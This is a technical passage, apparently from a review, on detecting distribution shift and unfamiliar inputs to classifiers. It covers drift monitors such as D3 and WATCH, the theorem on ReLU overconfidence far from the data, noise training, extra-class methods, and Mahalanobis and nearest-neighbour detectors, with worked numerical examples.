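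A monitor can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier succeeds, the distributions differ. The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3), one of the two monitors in the experiments by Fellicious and colleagues, uses logistic regression as its classifier. By default it compares 100 old inputs with 10 new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUROC reaches 0.7.

An extreme shift makes this task easy, but a single extreme input is again not enough. If the classifier recognises one of the ten new inputs perfectly and is at chance on the other nine, the AUROC is 0.55. It must recognise four of the ten to reach 0.7. With so few new inputs, a classifier that had learned nothing would still exceed 0.7 by chance in about one test in fifty, assuming that it is scored on inputs it was not trained on. Logistic regression also separates old from new inputs along a single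 direction, so it could miss extreme inputs scattered evenly on all sides of the old data.

The other monitor that Fellicious and colleagues use, the One-Class Drift Detector (OCDD), is built from a novelty detector. A one-class SVM learns a boundary around the old data and marks everything outside it as an outlier. The monitor raises an alarm when more than 30% of the last 250 inputs are outliers, so it can mark 75 extreme inputs in one window without raising an alarm. An operator who also checked individual outliers would notice the first one immediately.

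After an alarm, the recent window often contains both old and new data. Fellicious and colleagues select the inputs that look most clearly new for retraining. They score the results from 0 to 1, rewarding both accuracy and the use of few labels. For D3, the selection raised this score from 0.73 to 0.75 on airline data, but lowered it from 0.93 to 0.81 on an artificial stream with abrupt changes, because the last few inputs in that stream already came from the new distribution.

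### Harmless changes

The Hellinger distance depends on how much the old and new data overlap, not on the classifier's confidence. In the earlier example of two displaced classes, all the scores rose by 6 and the margin density fell by only about one percentage point. The Hellinger distance between the old and new scores would be about 1.0, out of a maximum of 1.41. But it would be just as large if the classifier labelled all the displaced inputs correctly.

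Sethi and Kantardzic say feature monitors raise false alarms because they give every feature equal weight, whether or not the classifier needs it. These monitors can also miss a change in a rare class, since it affects only a small part of the data. Reducing the features to a few principal components, the main directions in which the data vary, saves computation but doesn't remove the false alarms. The studies that Sethi and Kantardzic review disagree on whether to monitor the components with the most variance or the least.

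Larger windows make the problem worse because they make tiny shifts easier to detect. Suppose the mean of a normally distributed feature moves by a twentieth of its standard deviation, which would affect few classifiers. In a window of 1,000 inputs with 32 bins, the expected distance rises from 0.088 to about 0.092, well within the noise. With 100,000 inputs and the same bins, it rises from 0.009 to about 0.027, or about 16 standard deviations of the noise.

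### Recent benchmarks of label-free monitors

Published tests give only limited guidance on which monitor to choose. Lukats and colleagues found 61 publications on drift detection without labels and rejected 15 because the descriptions were too imprecise to implement. Of the ten algorithms that met all their criteria, they excluded three that were too slow or depended on chance and tested the other seven on 11 real data streams. They recommend D3, the Image-Based Drift Detector, and Semi-Parametric Log-Likelihood, which models the reference data as a mixture of normal distributions. The best choice among these three depends on the performance measure.

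The true drift times were known for only one of the 11 streams, so for the rest the benchmark scored each monitor by how well a classifier performed when the monitor's alarms triggered retraining. On several real streams this measure favours monitors that raise more alarms, because frequent retraining helps even when nothing has changed.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, avoid this problem by adding artificial drift at known points to seven real data sets. They compared 14 monitors, most of which track errors with labels. One that does not is ABCD(X), which monitors only the features. Its average ranks varied widely, with 1 as the best possible rank and 14 as the worst:

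| Type of drift | Abrupt | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| All features rearranged in a new order | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Inputs with high values of one feature removed | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| One class becomes rarer | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| One class receives a different label | 13.1 | 13.1 |

Rearranging the features is the closest of these tests to an extreme shift, because nearly every feature suddenly takes another's values. In the abrupt version, ABCD(X) ranked first on all seven data sets, ahead of every monitor with access to labels. A monitor that compares inputs can therefore do very well on changes that a margin monitor may miss.

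ABCD(X) could not have detected relabelled classes, because relabelling leaves the inputs unchanged. Cerqueira and colleagues explain its poor result on rarer classes in the same way, but removing inputs of one class normally changes the input distribution. So does removing all inputs above the median of one feature. ABCD(X) had the data to detect both of these changes but was not sensitive enough. A novelty detector would probably have missed them too, because neither test introduced new kinds of input.

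The benchmark probably understates the false alarms to expect in practice, because Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled each data set before adding the drift. Shuffling removed seasonal and other natural changes, which are harmless but would trigger a feature monitor.

### WATCH: separating mild from harmful changes

WATCH, the monitoring system by Prinster and colleagues that introduced the sepsis example, is designed to ignore harmless changes in the inputs but detect harmful ones. Its main test needs labels. For a model that predicts a number, the strangeness score is the size of the prediction error, |y − prediction|. WATCH converts each score into a conformal p-value and breaks ties at random, so that the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as nothing changes.

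The test then works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each new p-value, bets on whether it will be small or large. The p-value multiplies the wealth by:

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

The gambler chooses ε = −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to abstain. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread and independent, no strategy gains on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the whole life of the monitor, which a test with a 1% false-alarm rate in every window does not do.

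A single input can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 takes at least 12 inputs, however strange they are. It usually takes more because WATCH divides the wealth between several bets.

Without further adjustment, this test also reacts to improvements. Suppose half of the calibration patients are young, with prediction errors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half are older, with errors between 1 and 2. If the hospital then sees only young patients, all p-values lie between 0.5 and 1. A gambler who always bets on large p-values would typically reach 100 after about 21 patients, even though the predictions have become more accurate on average.

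WATCH corrects for this by weighting each calibration input in proportion to the ratio of its new probability density to its old one. In the example, young patients get a weight of 2 and older ones get 0, which spreads the p-values evenly again and removes the gambler's advantage. To estimate the ratio, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, much as D3 does.

A second betting test uses only the inputs and scores each one by its distance from its nearest neighbours. The reweighting begins once this test has gathered enough evidence of a change. Together, the two tests also indicate what kind of shift has occurred. If only the input test reacts, the reweighting has absorbed a mild covariate shift. If both react, WATCH diagnoses an extreme covariate shift. If only the main test reacts, that suggests a change in P(Y|X). The diagnosis is less certain when the inputs and P(Y|X)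 change together, because both tests would then react as they do to an extreme covariate shift.

Reweighting cannot work outside the support of the calibration data, because there are no calibration inputs there to upweight. If every new patient is older than anyone in the calibration data, a good estimator gives the new patient nearly all the weight. The p-value then depends almost entirely on the random tie-break and looks normal, while the model's prediction interval grows to include every possible answer. Prinster and colleagues treat such an interval as a failure and replace the random tie-break with its lowest value, which pushes the p-value towards zero and lets the gambler win.

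Whether a shift counts as extreme therefore depends partly on the estimator. In a simulation with a shift that logistic regression could not model, WATCH raised an alarm with logistic regression but not with a small neural network. The false-alarm limit also requires the estimated weights to be correct and, once reweighting has begun, the calibration set to be large enough to represent the old data exactly. All later p-values share that set, which creates the same dependence that makes pooling conformal p-values unsafe.

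Prinster and colleagues tested different degrees of covariate shift on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by brightening some of the images. When the images were only slightly brighter and more than half were unchanged, the test without reweighting quickly raised an alarm and WATCH did not. With medium brightening and 40% of the images unchanged, the wealth in WATCH rose but stayed below the threshold. With the strongest brightening and 30% unchanged, WATCH raised an alarm. These results are averages over only five runs, and brightness and the share of altered images increased together, so it is unclear which one caused the alarm. The experiment also did not include a complete shift.

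The published detection delays were measured on changes in P(Y|X), not on extreme covariate shifts. WATCH needed an average of 116 inputs to detect the change in medical spending data, 173 in superconductor data and 190 in bicycle rental data. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, an earlier method that tracks how often the prediction intervals miss the true value needed 537, 803 and 603. The test without reweighting was about as fast as WATCH, so reweighting caused no noticeable delay.

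The advantage is smaller under a weaker guarantee that limits only how often false alarms occur. On the bicycle data, WATCH then needed 156 inputs and the earlier method 154, but WATCH ran in about 0.9 seconds instead of 138.

The table compares drift monitors with novelty detectors.

| | Drift monitor | Novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of decision | A window or stream of inputs | A single input |
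| Delay | Until enough changed inputs have arrived: 7 in the Hellinger example, 116 to 190 for WATCH after a change in P(Y\|X) | Almost none if the first changed input is strange enough |
| Typical miss | One extreme input among many normal ones; without labels, also new labels for the same inputs | A changed mixture of familiar inputs |
| Typical false alarm | A harmless change in the population, such as a new season | A rare input that the classifier labels correctly |
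| Response | Check some labels, then reweight, recalibrate or retrain | Withhold the prediction and refer the input to a person |

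## Why a classifier can grow more confident far from its training data

A shift of every feature can push inputs past the margin into a region where the classifier is nearly certain. For example, suppose a classifier has a single feature x, and its raw score for the positive class, known as the logit, is 2x. The logistic function gives a probability of 88% at x = 1 and 99.9999998% at x = 10. If all the training inputs lay between −2 and 2, they provide no evidence for the second figure, which comes from extending the same straight line beyond that range.

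### The theorem for ReLU networks

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the same thing happens in neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For almost every input x, multiplying x by a growing factor α makes the softmax confidence in one of the classes approach 100%.

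The proof starts from the fact that every ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, each class score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The input space therefore consists of finitely many regions, each with its own weights. These regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. A ray from the origin cannot leave a region and come back to it later, so it must eventually enter a last region and stay there. In that region, the score of class k is:

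fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

Because the weights vₖ and the constant aₖ no longer change, the class with the largest vₖ · x eventually has the highest score, and its lead grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns a lead of 5 into odds of about 148 to 1, and a lead of 15 into more than 3 million to 1.

Suppose three classes have the scores 3x, 2x + 5 and 1 − x in the last region. At x = 4, the second class leads with a probability of 73%. At x = 10, the first class leads with 99.3%, and at x = 20 it reaches 99.99997%. The constant 5, which favoured the second class closer to the data, now hardly matters. Far from the data, the predicted class depends only on the slopes, which training adjusted to separate inputs elsewhere.

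The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights vₖ in the same region. If the first two classes in the example both had slope 3, the second would keep its lead of 5 and stay at 99.3% at any distance. A tie therefore keeps confidence from reaching 100% but can still leave it high. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav et al., 2019) points out that only a tie for the steepest slope matters, and that such ties are unlikely because nothing in training enforces them.

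Other types of unit give different results. GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, is common in transformers, the networks behind most language models. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to fit the curve x². A single GELU unit grows in only one direction, but 14 of the networks contained units that grew in opposite directions, and their outputs grew without limit on both sides. The remaining network's output levelled off on one side. Sigmoid units have bounded outputs, so the scores of a sigmoid network level off too. In Vernekar and colleagues' tests, sigmoid networks were still overconfident on some distant inputs, but on fewer than ReLU networks were.

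Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, also limits the scores. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded at any distance from the data. They also trained ordinary networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins larger than any in the training data. The networks explained 50% of the variance with layer normalisation and 31% without it. But bounded scores can still produce high confidence. If one class's score can lead by at most 10, its confidence can reach 99.995%.

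### Rescaling and rejection

A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. In the example with three classes, T = 10 lowers the confidence at x = 10 from 99.3% to 61%, but at x = 100 it is still 99.99%. Any fixed temperature only moves the overconfident region further out. With two classes, dividing by T also doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence, so a detector with its threshold adjusted to match would flag the same inputs as before.

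A reject option, which withholds the answer when confidence is below a threshold, also fails. The classifier assigns higher confidence to distant inputs than to most of its training data, so it would reject ordinary inputs first. Vernekar and colleagues extend the argument to entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. Entropy approaches zero as one probability approaches 100%, for distant inputs as well as for clear, familiar ones.

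### Scores that fade with distance

Radial basis function (RBF) networks have the opposite behaviour. Their scores depend on how close an input x is to each training input xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

The weights αₖₗ come from training, and γ controls how quickly the influence of a training input fades. Far from all of them, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that each probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies:

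r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With three classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability is within one percentage point of 33.3% at distances of 2.85 or more, and within a tenth of a point at 3.23 or more. Hein and colleagues called finding a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

They regard low confidence far from the data as a minimal requirement for any classifier. Rocha and colleagues partly disagree, because a model that has found the correct rule can be right at any distance. For example, a ReLU network can learn |x| from a short interval around zero and extend it almost without error. In one of their tests, the training data and the correct type of rule were together enough to determine the answers to 56.3% of distant queries, yet distance-based uncertainty measures ranked those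 queries as the most uncertain. However, ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers to the same queries, so their confidence did not show that they had found the correct rule.

### When inputs are bounded

The theorem for ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues tested whether this range prevents the problem. They took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1. They then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. At a factor of 8.1, almost nine in ten pixel values end up at the maximum, so the images look badly overexposed, but a camera could produce them.

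Software often sets no such limit on tables of sensor readings. A faulty update that multiplied every reading by a thousand would create almost exactly the case in the theorem.

### Deep networks with falling confidence

Confidence does not always rise with distance from the training data, and in practice it works moderately well for recognising unfamiliar images. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) trained an 18-layer image network on one of five data sets and treated images from the other four as novel. Averaged over all five choices of training set, the highest softmax probability separated familiar from novel images with an AUROC of 87.7%.

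Their explanation is that a deep network acts as a filter for the features that distinguish its training classes. A novel image usually lacks these features or has them in unusual combinations, so the last layer receives a weaker signal. If the classes are arranged evenly in that layer, the confidence is roughly:

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−m(1/(K − 1) + c)))

Here, m is the strength of the signal and c, between −1 and 1, measures how well its pattern matches the closest class. In a network trained on three handwritten digits, one image of a digit had m = 9.8 and c = 0.64, and the formula gives a confidence above 99.99%. One image of clothing had m = 1.5 and c = 0.25. The formula gives 61% for this image, and the network's actual confidence was 56%.

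The even arrangement of the last layer's weights helps the network detect unfamiliar images. When Pearce and colleagues fixed those weights in uneven arrangements, accuracy on the digits stayed above 99%, but the AUROC for distinguishing digits from images of clothing fell from 98.6% to between 69% and 74%. High accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't show that a network's confidence will fall on unfamiliar data.

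They also estimated why the AUROC fell short of 100%. Extrapolation and ambiguous training images together accounted for 4.2 percentage points of the shortfall. The other 7.4 points came from novel images whose last-layer features overlapped with those of familiar ones. A network first trained on a large image collection and then adapted to a smaller task had almost none of these problems, with an average AUROC of 99.0%. These figures apply to unrelated image collections with a normal range of brightness, so they are weak evidence about inputs with extreme values.

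Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern across eight image and text data sets, three ways of training and several architectures, including a transformer. They measured how strange a set of test inputs was by training a simple classifier to distinguish those inputs from the training data. The stranger the inputs, the closer the network's output came to a constant. This constant was roughly the best prediction possible without using the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data.

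The signal from strange inputs shrank as it passed through the later layers, until the network's built-in constants dominated the output. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size, so it does not contradict the theorem for ReLU networks. Their Amazon reviews data set probably exaggerates the effect, because they kept only the shifted reviews that the model misclassified, and a classifier tends to be less confident about its errors anyway.

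They also report two exceptions, in which the network's output moved away from the constant. One was a digit classifier given images deliberately altered to mislead it. The other was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, tested on photographs with random bright and dark pixels. Its estimates rose with the amount of noise, possibly because it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. In both cases the signal inside the network became stronger.

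Even where the pattern holds, the constant is a useful warning only if the training classes are balanced. With ten equally common classes, confidence falls towards 10%. If 98% of the training data come from normal operation, the classifier's output moves towards a 98% probability of normal operation, which is dangerous during an unfamiliar accident.

Kang and colleagues show how a different training target can avoid this. Their network predicted the reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten balanced classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so a network whose output moves towards the averages will abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became less like the training data, while a standard classifier almost never abstained.

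### Which pattern to expect

Confidence is most likely to rise when a network has few input features, no layer normalisation and inputs that can take very large values. With few features, the network has little to filter, and the simplest way to make an unusual input is to magnify a normal one. In a ReLU network, this also strengthens the signal in every layer, apart from the effect of the bias terms. Confidence is more likely to fall when a deep network has many inputs of limited range and the shift removes the patterns it detects.

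A classifier that uses 19 or 41 reactor readings is closer to the first case. Its confidence could still fall in a particular accident, because the theorem covers only the limit of very large inputs. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict when or how far an output will move towards the constant, so an engineer would have to test this for each network and each kind of shift.

### Training on noise

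One fix is to train the network to give low confidence on inputs that certainly belong to no class. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the network's highest class probability on them. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches the neighbourhood of each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and applies the penalty there.

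On CIFAR-10, both versions reduced average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%. When Hein and colleagues altered the noise to maximize confidence, it reached 98.5% with the simpler version and 11.2% with ACET. Neither version increased the error on normal test images. ACET also reduced average confidence on pictures of house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3%, but confidence remained at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs from a hundred other classes. Training on noise helped with structureless images and some unrelated ones, but not with novel images that closely resembled the training data.

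Hein and colleagues also repeated the magnification test for networks trained on four data sets:

| Training data | Median factor, standard training | Median factor, ACET | Over 95% confident in valid range, standard training | Over 95% confident in valid range, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
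| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The theorem still applies after this training, so a large enough factor always produces high confidence. For digits, the required factor is so large that the problem has practically disappeared. For CIFAR-100, the median factor did not change, but the images no longer caused overconfidence once their pixel values were brought back into the valid range. Noise training is therefore much more useful for bounded inputs than for unbounded ones.

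The noise also has to cover enough of the input space. Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier on two clusters of points in a plane and penalised confidence only in a narrow zone around them. The classifier still assigned high confidence to many points further out. Spreading the penalised points across the whole test area fixed this, but no finite sample can fill an unbounded space.

### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

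A classifier can have an extra class for unfamiliar inputs instead of lowering every probability. In Vernekar and colleagues' experiment, this worked even when the training examples for that class came only from the narrow zone. But an ordinary extra class isn't guaranteed to have the highest score far from the training data, because its score there also follows a straight line. It scores highest only in directions where its slope is the steepest.

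In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) give the extra class a score that grows faster. Their method, PreLoad, computes the ordinary scores from the features in the network's last hidden layer, and the extra score from the squares of those features, with only positive weights. Suppose there is one feature g, an ordinary class has the score 10g, and the extra class has the score 0.1g² − 5. At g = 5 the scores are 50 and −2.5, so the ordinary class is far ahead. Above about g = 100, the extra class leads by a margin that grows with g.

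Rashid and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, under a condition similar to that of Hein and colleagues, the extra class has the highest probability far enough out in almost every direction. The proof does not give this distance, which depends on the weights the network learns from 300,000 unrelated images.

The tests of PreLoad used noise multiplied by 10,000, noise shifted by 10,000 units in a random direction, and ordinary novel images. The table gives the share of novel inputs that each method accepted as normal, at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. All the networks were trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes on the unrelated images. The density model is a detector fitted to the internal features of a trained network.

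| Method | Magnified noise | Noise shifted in a random direction | Ordinary novel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100.0% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20.0% | 40.0% | 5.7% |
| Density model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The results for the ordinary extra class are averages over five training runs. Their reported standard errors, 20.0 and 24.5 percentage points, are exactly what would result if one run in the first test and two in the second had failed completely and the others had made no mistakes. This fits the slope explanation, since a small difference between runs can decide which class has the steepest slope. PreLoad removes this element of chance. On ordinary novel images it did no better than the simpler extra class, so its advantage is limited to distant inputs. Those inputs were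 tested at only one, very large shift, so performance at intermediate distances is unknown.

### Output layers that depend on distance

Another approach is to give a deep network an output layer similar to an RBF network. *probly* (2026) describes one such method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Its output layer is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases with distance from the training data. This layer measures distance between the network's internal features, so it can detect an input far from the training data only if the input's features are also far from those of the training data.

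SNGP therefore uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each layer can stretch distances. It combines this with residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If the distance between g(x) and g(y) is at most c times the distance between x and y, with c below 1, the block preserves at least 1 − c of the original distance. With c = 0.9, ten such blocks might preserve only a ten-billionth of it, so the guarantee can be very weak in a deep network. The tests in *probly* use a limit of 6.0, for which this calculation guarantees nothing, so any success there has to come from how the network behaves in practice.

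According to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP matches an ensemble of separately trained networks at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little more computation than running one network. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues compared 17 methods in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). They used 13 data sets with real inputs and artificial target values so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty, and SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to it. But their tasks were to predict numbers, so they did not measure a classifier's confidence under an extreme shift.

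Posterior Network, which *probly* also describes, replaces softmax with a count of evidence. For each class, it multiplies the number of training examples by the density of that class at the new input's features, then adds 1. If each of three classes has 1,000 examples and the densities are 0.5, 0 and 0, the counts are 501, 1 and 1, and the first class gets a probability of 99.6%. If all the densities are zero, every count is 1 and each class gets 33.3%.

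*PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem for a related method. The proof uses the fact that, in the last region, the features of αx move in a straight line as α grows. This movement makes ReLU networks with a softmax output overconfident, but it also carries the features away from all the training data, so their density falls to zero. The theorem requires the features to respond to the input in independent ways, and it applies only in the limit of very large α. At moderate distances, a novel input can still have the same features as a familiar one, and an output layer that receives only those features cannot distinguish them.

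## Detectors that measure distance from the training data

A detector can measure how far an input lies from the training data without using the classifier's confidence. Four classical methods work directly on the input features: Mahalanobis distance, distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, the one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest. Engineers also apply such methods to the features inside a neural network, where the result depends on which features the network has learned to extract.

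We can compare them on a classifier that uses 20 features to distinguish two equally common classes, A and B. Within each class, the features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, and every feature has a mean of −1 in class A and +1 in class B. The best possible classifier computes the log odds of class B as 2(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀), which averages −40 for class A and +40 for class B, so it almost never makes a mistake.

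A fault then moves all class A inputs so that every feature averages +3, and their log odds average 120. The classifier labels them B with more confidence than it has in class B inputs, and half of its answers are wrong.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector summarises each class by its mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. The squared distance of an input x from the class is:

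D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The detector computes D² for every class and uses the smallest as its score. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) describes the common version, in which all classes share one Σ.

In the example, Σ has no effect because the features are independent with unit spread, so D² is the sum of the 20 squared deviations from the class mean. For a normal class B input, each squared deviation averages 1 and D² averages 20. D² follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, so an alarm threshold of 45.3 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For a shifted input, each squared deviation from B's mean averages 1 + 2² = 5, so D² averages 100, with a standard deviation of 19. The detector catches more than 99.9% of these inputs. Their squared distance from A's mean is even larger, about 340.

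The method assumes that each class forms a single elliptical cloud. If a machine normally runs at either low or high power and both states have the same label, the mean lies between them. An input at that mean gets a distance of zero, although the machine doesn't normally run at that power.

The mean and covariance also have to be estimated from enough data. With 20 features, Σ contains 210 distinct values. If an engineer estimates the mean and Σ from only 40 inputs of class B, new normal inputs have an average D² of 44 instead of 20, and about 39% of them exceed the threshold of 45.3. With 1,000 inputs, the false-alarm rate stays below 0.2%. Setting the threshold on held-out data corrects the false-alarm rate when the sample is small, but the distances remain noisy and the detector misses more novel inputs.

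Σ has no inverse when there are fewer inputs than features. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ when the matrix is close to having no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that a detector of unfamiliar user requests performed poorly when its covariance was estimated from 60 data points, and proposes covariance estimators designed for small samples.

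### Adding up deviations or taking the largest

Each reading of a shifted input lies only about two standard deviations above class B's mean, and almost 5% of normal class B readings deviate that much. The evidence of a shift is strong only because D² adds it up over 20 features.

A detector could instead use the largest single deviation, as many control rooms do when they set a separate limit for each instrument. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1%, each of the 20 features can have a rate of only about 0.005%, so the limit is 4.06 standard deviations. A shifted reading exceeds this limit about 2% of the time, so the chance that at least one of 20 shifted readings does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third.

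The comparison reverses if a single feature moves a long way. The table shows the share of inputs each test catches at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Change relative to B's mean | Squared distance | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 features up by 2 | over 99.9% | 33% |
| Ten features up by 2 | 85% | 18% |
| One feature up by 5 | 46% | 83% |

In the last row, the one deviant feature adds 25 to D², bringing the average to 45, just below the threshold. The 19 ordinary features add only noise to the sum. They matter less in a test based on the largest deviation, because they raise its limit only slightly.

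An engineer can run both tests and allow each a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which raises the thresholds to 47.5 and 4.21. Together, the tests still catch over 99.9% of the inputs in the first row and at least 78% of those in the last, so adding the second test lowers the detection rate very little here.

In this example, the single deviant feature is also the less dangerous case. It changes the log odds of a class B input by 10 in either direction, so at worst they fall from 40 to 30, and the classifier is still right. A classifier that relied mostly on that one feature could be wrong, and would need the second test more.

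Tests on brain recordings agree with the calculation for broad shifts. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), Mahalanobis distance computed inside a network outperformed detectors based on the network's predictions when the recordings had shuffled channels, a different reference electrode or a different sampling rate. Each of these changes can alter many channels at once.

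### When the features vary together

Assuming that the features are independent favors the Mahalanobis detector. If every pair of features within each class had a correlation of 0.8, with the same means and spreads, the detector would barely detect the same shift of class A to +3.

The reason is easiest to see if D² is split into directions that vary independently of one another, the eigenvectors uⱼ of Σ. If λⱼ is the variance of the training data in direction uⱼ, then:

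D² = Σⱼ (uⱼ · (x − μ))² / λⱼ

A deviation therefore adds little to D² in a direction where the training data vary a lot. In the example, all features often rise or fall together, and the variance in that direction is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2. In each of the other 19 directions it is only 0.2. A shift of 2 in every feature has a squared length of 80 and lies entirely in the high-variance direction, so it adds 80/16.2, or 4.9, to D². The average D² rises from 20 to 24.9, and the detector catches about 1.2% of the shifted inputs.

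A rise of 2 in only one feature adds 19, nearly four times as much as the same rise in all of them. If ten features rise by 2 and ten fall by 2, the change adds 400, because such a pattern almost never occurs in the training data.

The correlation also makes the two classes overlap, and even the best classifier now mislabels 13% of normal inputs. It gives class B a probability of 92% at B's mean and 99.94% at +3, so its confidence again grows while the distance hardly changes.

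Plain Euclidean distance from B's mean does better because it does not discount the common direction, but it catches only about 14%. The average of the 20 features deviates by 2 or more in 2.6% of normal class B inputs, so one such input is weak evidence of a shift. The mean of 25 such inputs would be 11 standard deviations from B's mean, so a drift monitor could detect the shift from a small batch. In a power plant, many readings rise and fall together with the plant's output, so a fault that resembled a large change in output would be hard to detect from one set of readings.

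Poor modelling can cause the same problem even when the features are independent. If the detector ignores the labels and fits one mean and one covariance to both classes, it treats the difference between the classes as ordinary variation. The features then appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the original shift to +3 raises the average D² only from 20 to 27.6. The detector catches about 1% of the shifted inputs instead of nearly all of them.

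Contaminated training data do similar damage. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates how outliers in the training data can increase the covariance in the direction of novel inputs, which reduces those inputs' distance. If 5% of the training inputs labelled B lie around +3, the estimated variance in the common direction rises from 1 to 4.8. The average D² of shifted inputs then falls from 100 to 34, well below the threshold.

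### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

A nearest-neighbour detector needs no model of the data's shape. It keeps the training inputs, sorts them by their distance from a new input x and uses the distance to the k-th one as the score:

rₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

*Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000) introduced this score for finding outliers in databases. A common variant averages the distances to all k neighbours. Sun, Ming and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) that the method avoids inverting a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable.

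With independent features, 1,000 training inputs from class B and k = 10, a typical normal input is about 4.3 from its tenth-nearest neighbour. Only about one normal input in a thousand has a distance greater than about 6. For a typical input shifted to +3, the distance is about 8.7, so this detector also catches the shift. It also works for the machine with two power levels, because an input between the two states has no close neighbours in either.

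The choice of k depends on what the training data contain. If 50 of the 1,000 inputs are unnoticed faults around +3, the ten nearest neighbours of a new fault are all among them, and the detector rates it as more familiar than it should. Setting k to 100 helps because the hundredth neighbour lies outside the 50 faults. But if a normal operating state, such as start-up, occurs only five times in the training data, even the tenth neighbour of every start-up input belongs to another state, and each start-up may cause a false alarm. No single k suits both cases, so someone has to decide which small groups in the data are legitimate.

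The features' units also affect the distance. If one feature is a pressure in pascals with a standard deviation of 1,000 and the others have standard deviations near 1, the distance depends almost entirely on pressure. Standardising the features solves this but gives useless features as much weight as useful ones.

*Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) derives conditions under which the method separates normal from anomalous inputs. The paper assumes that normal inputs occupy a bounded region that anomalous inputs never enter. The Gaussian distributions in the example have no such boundary, so some errors are unavoidable.

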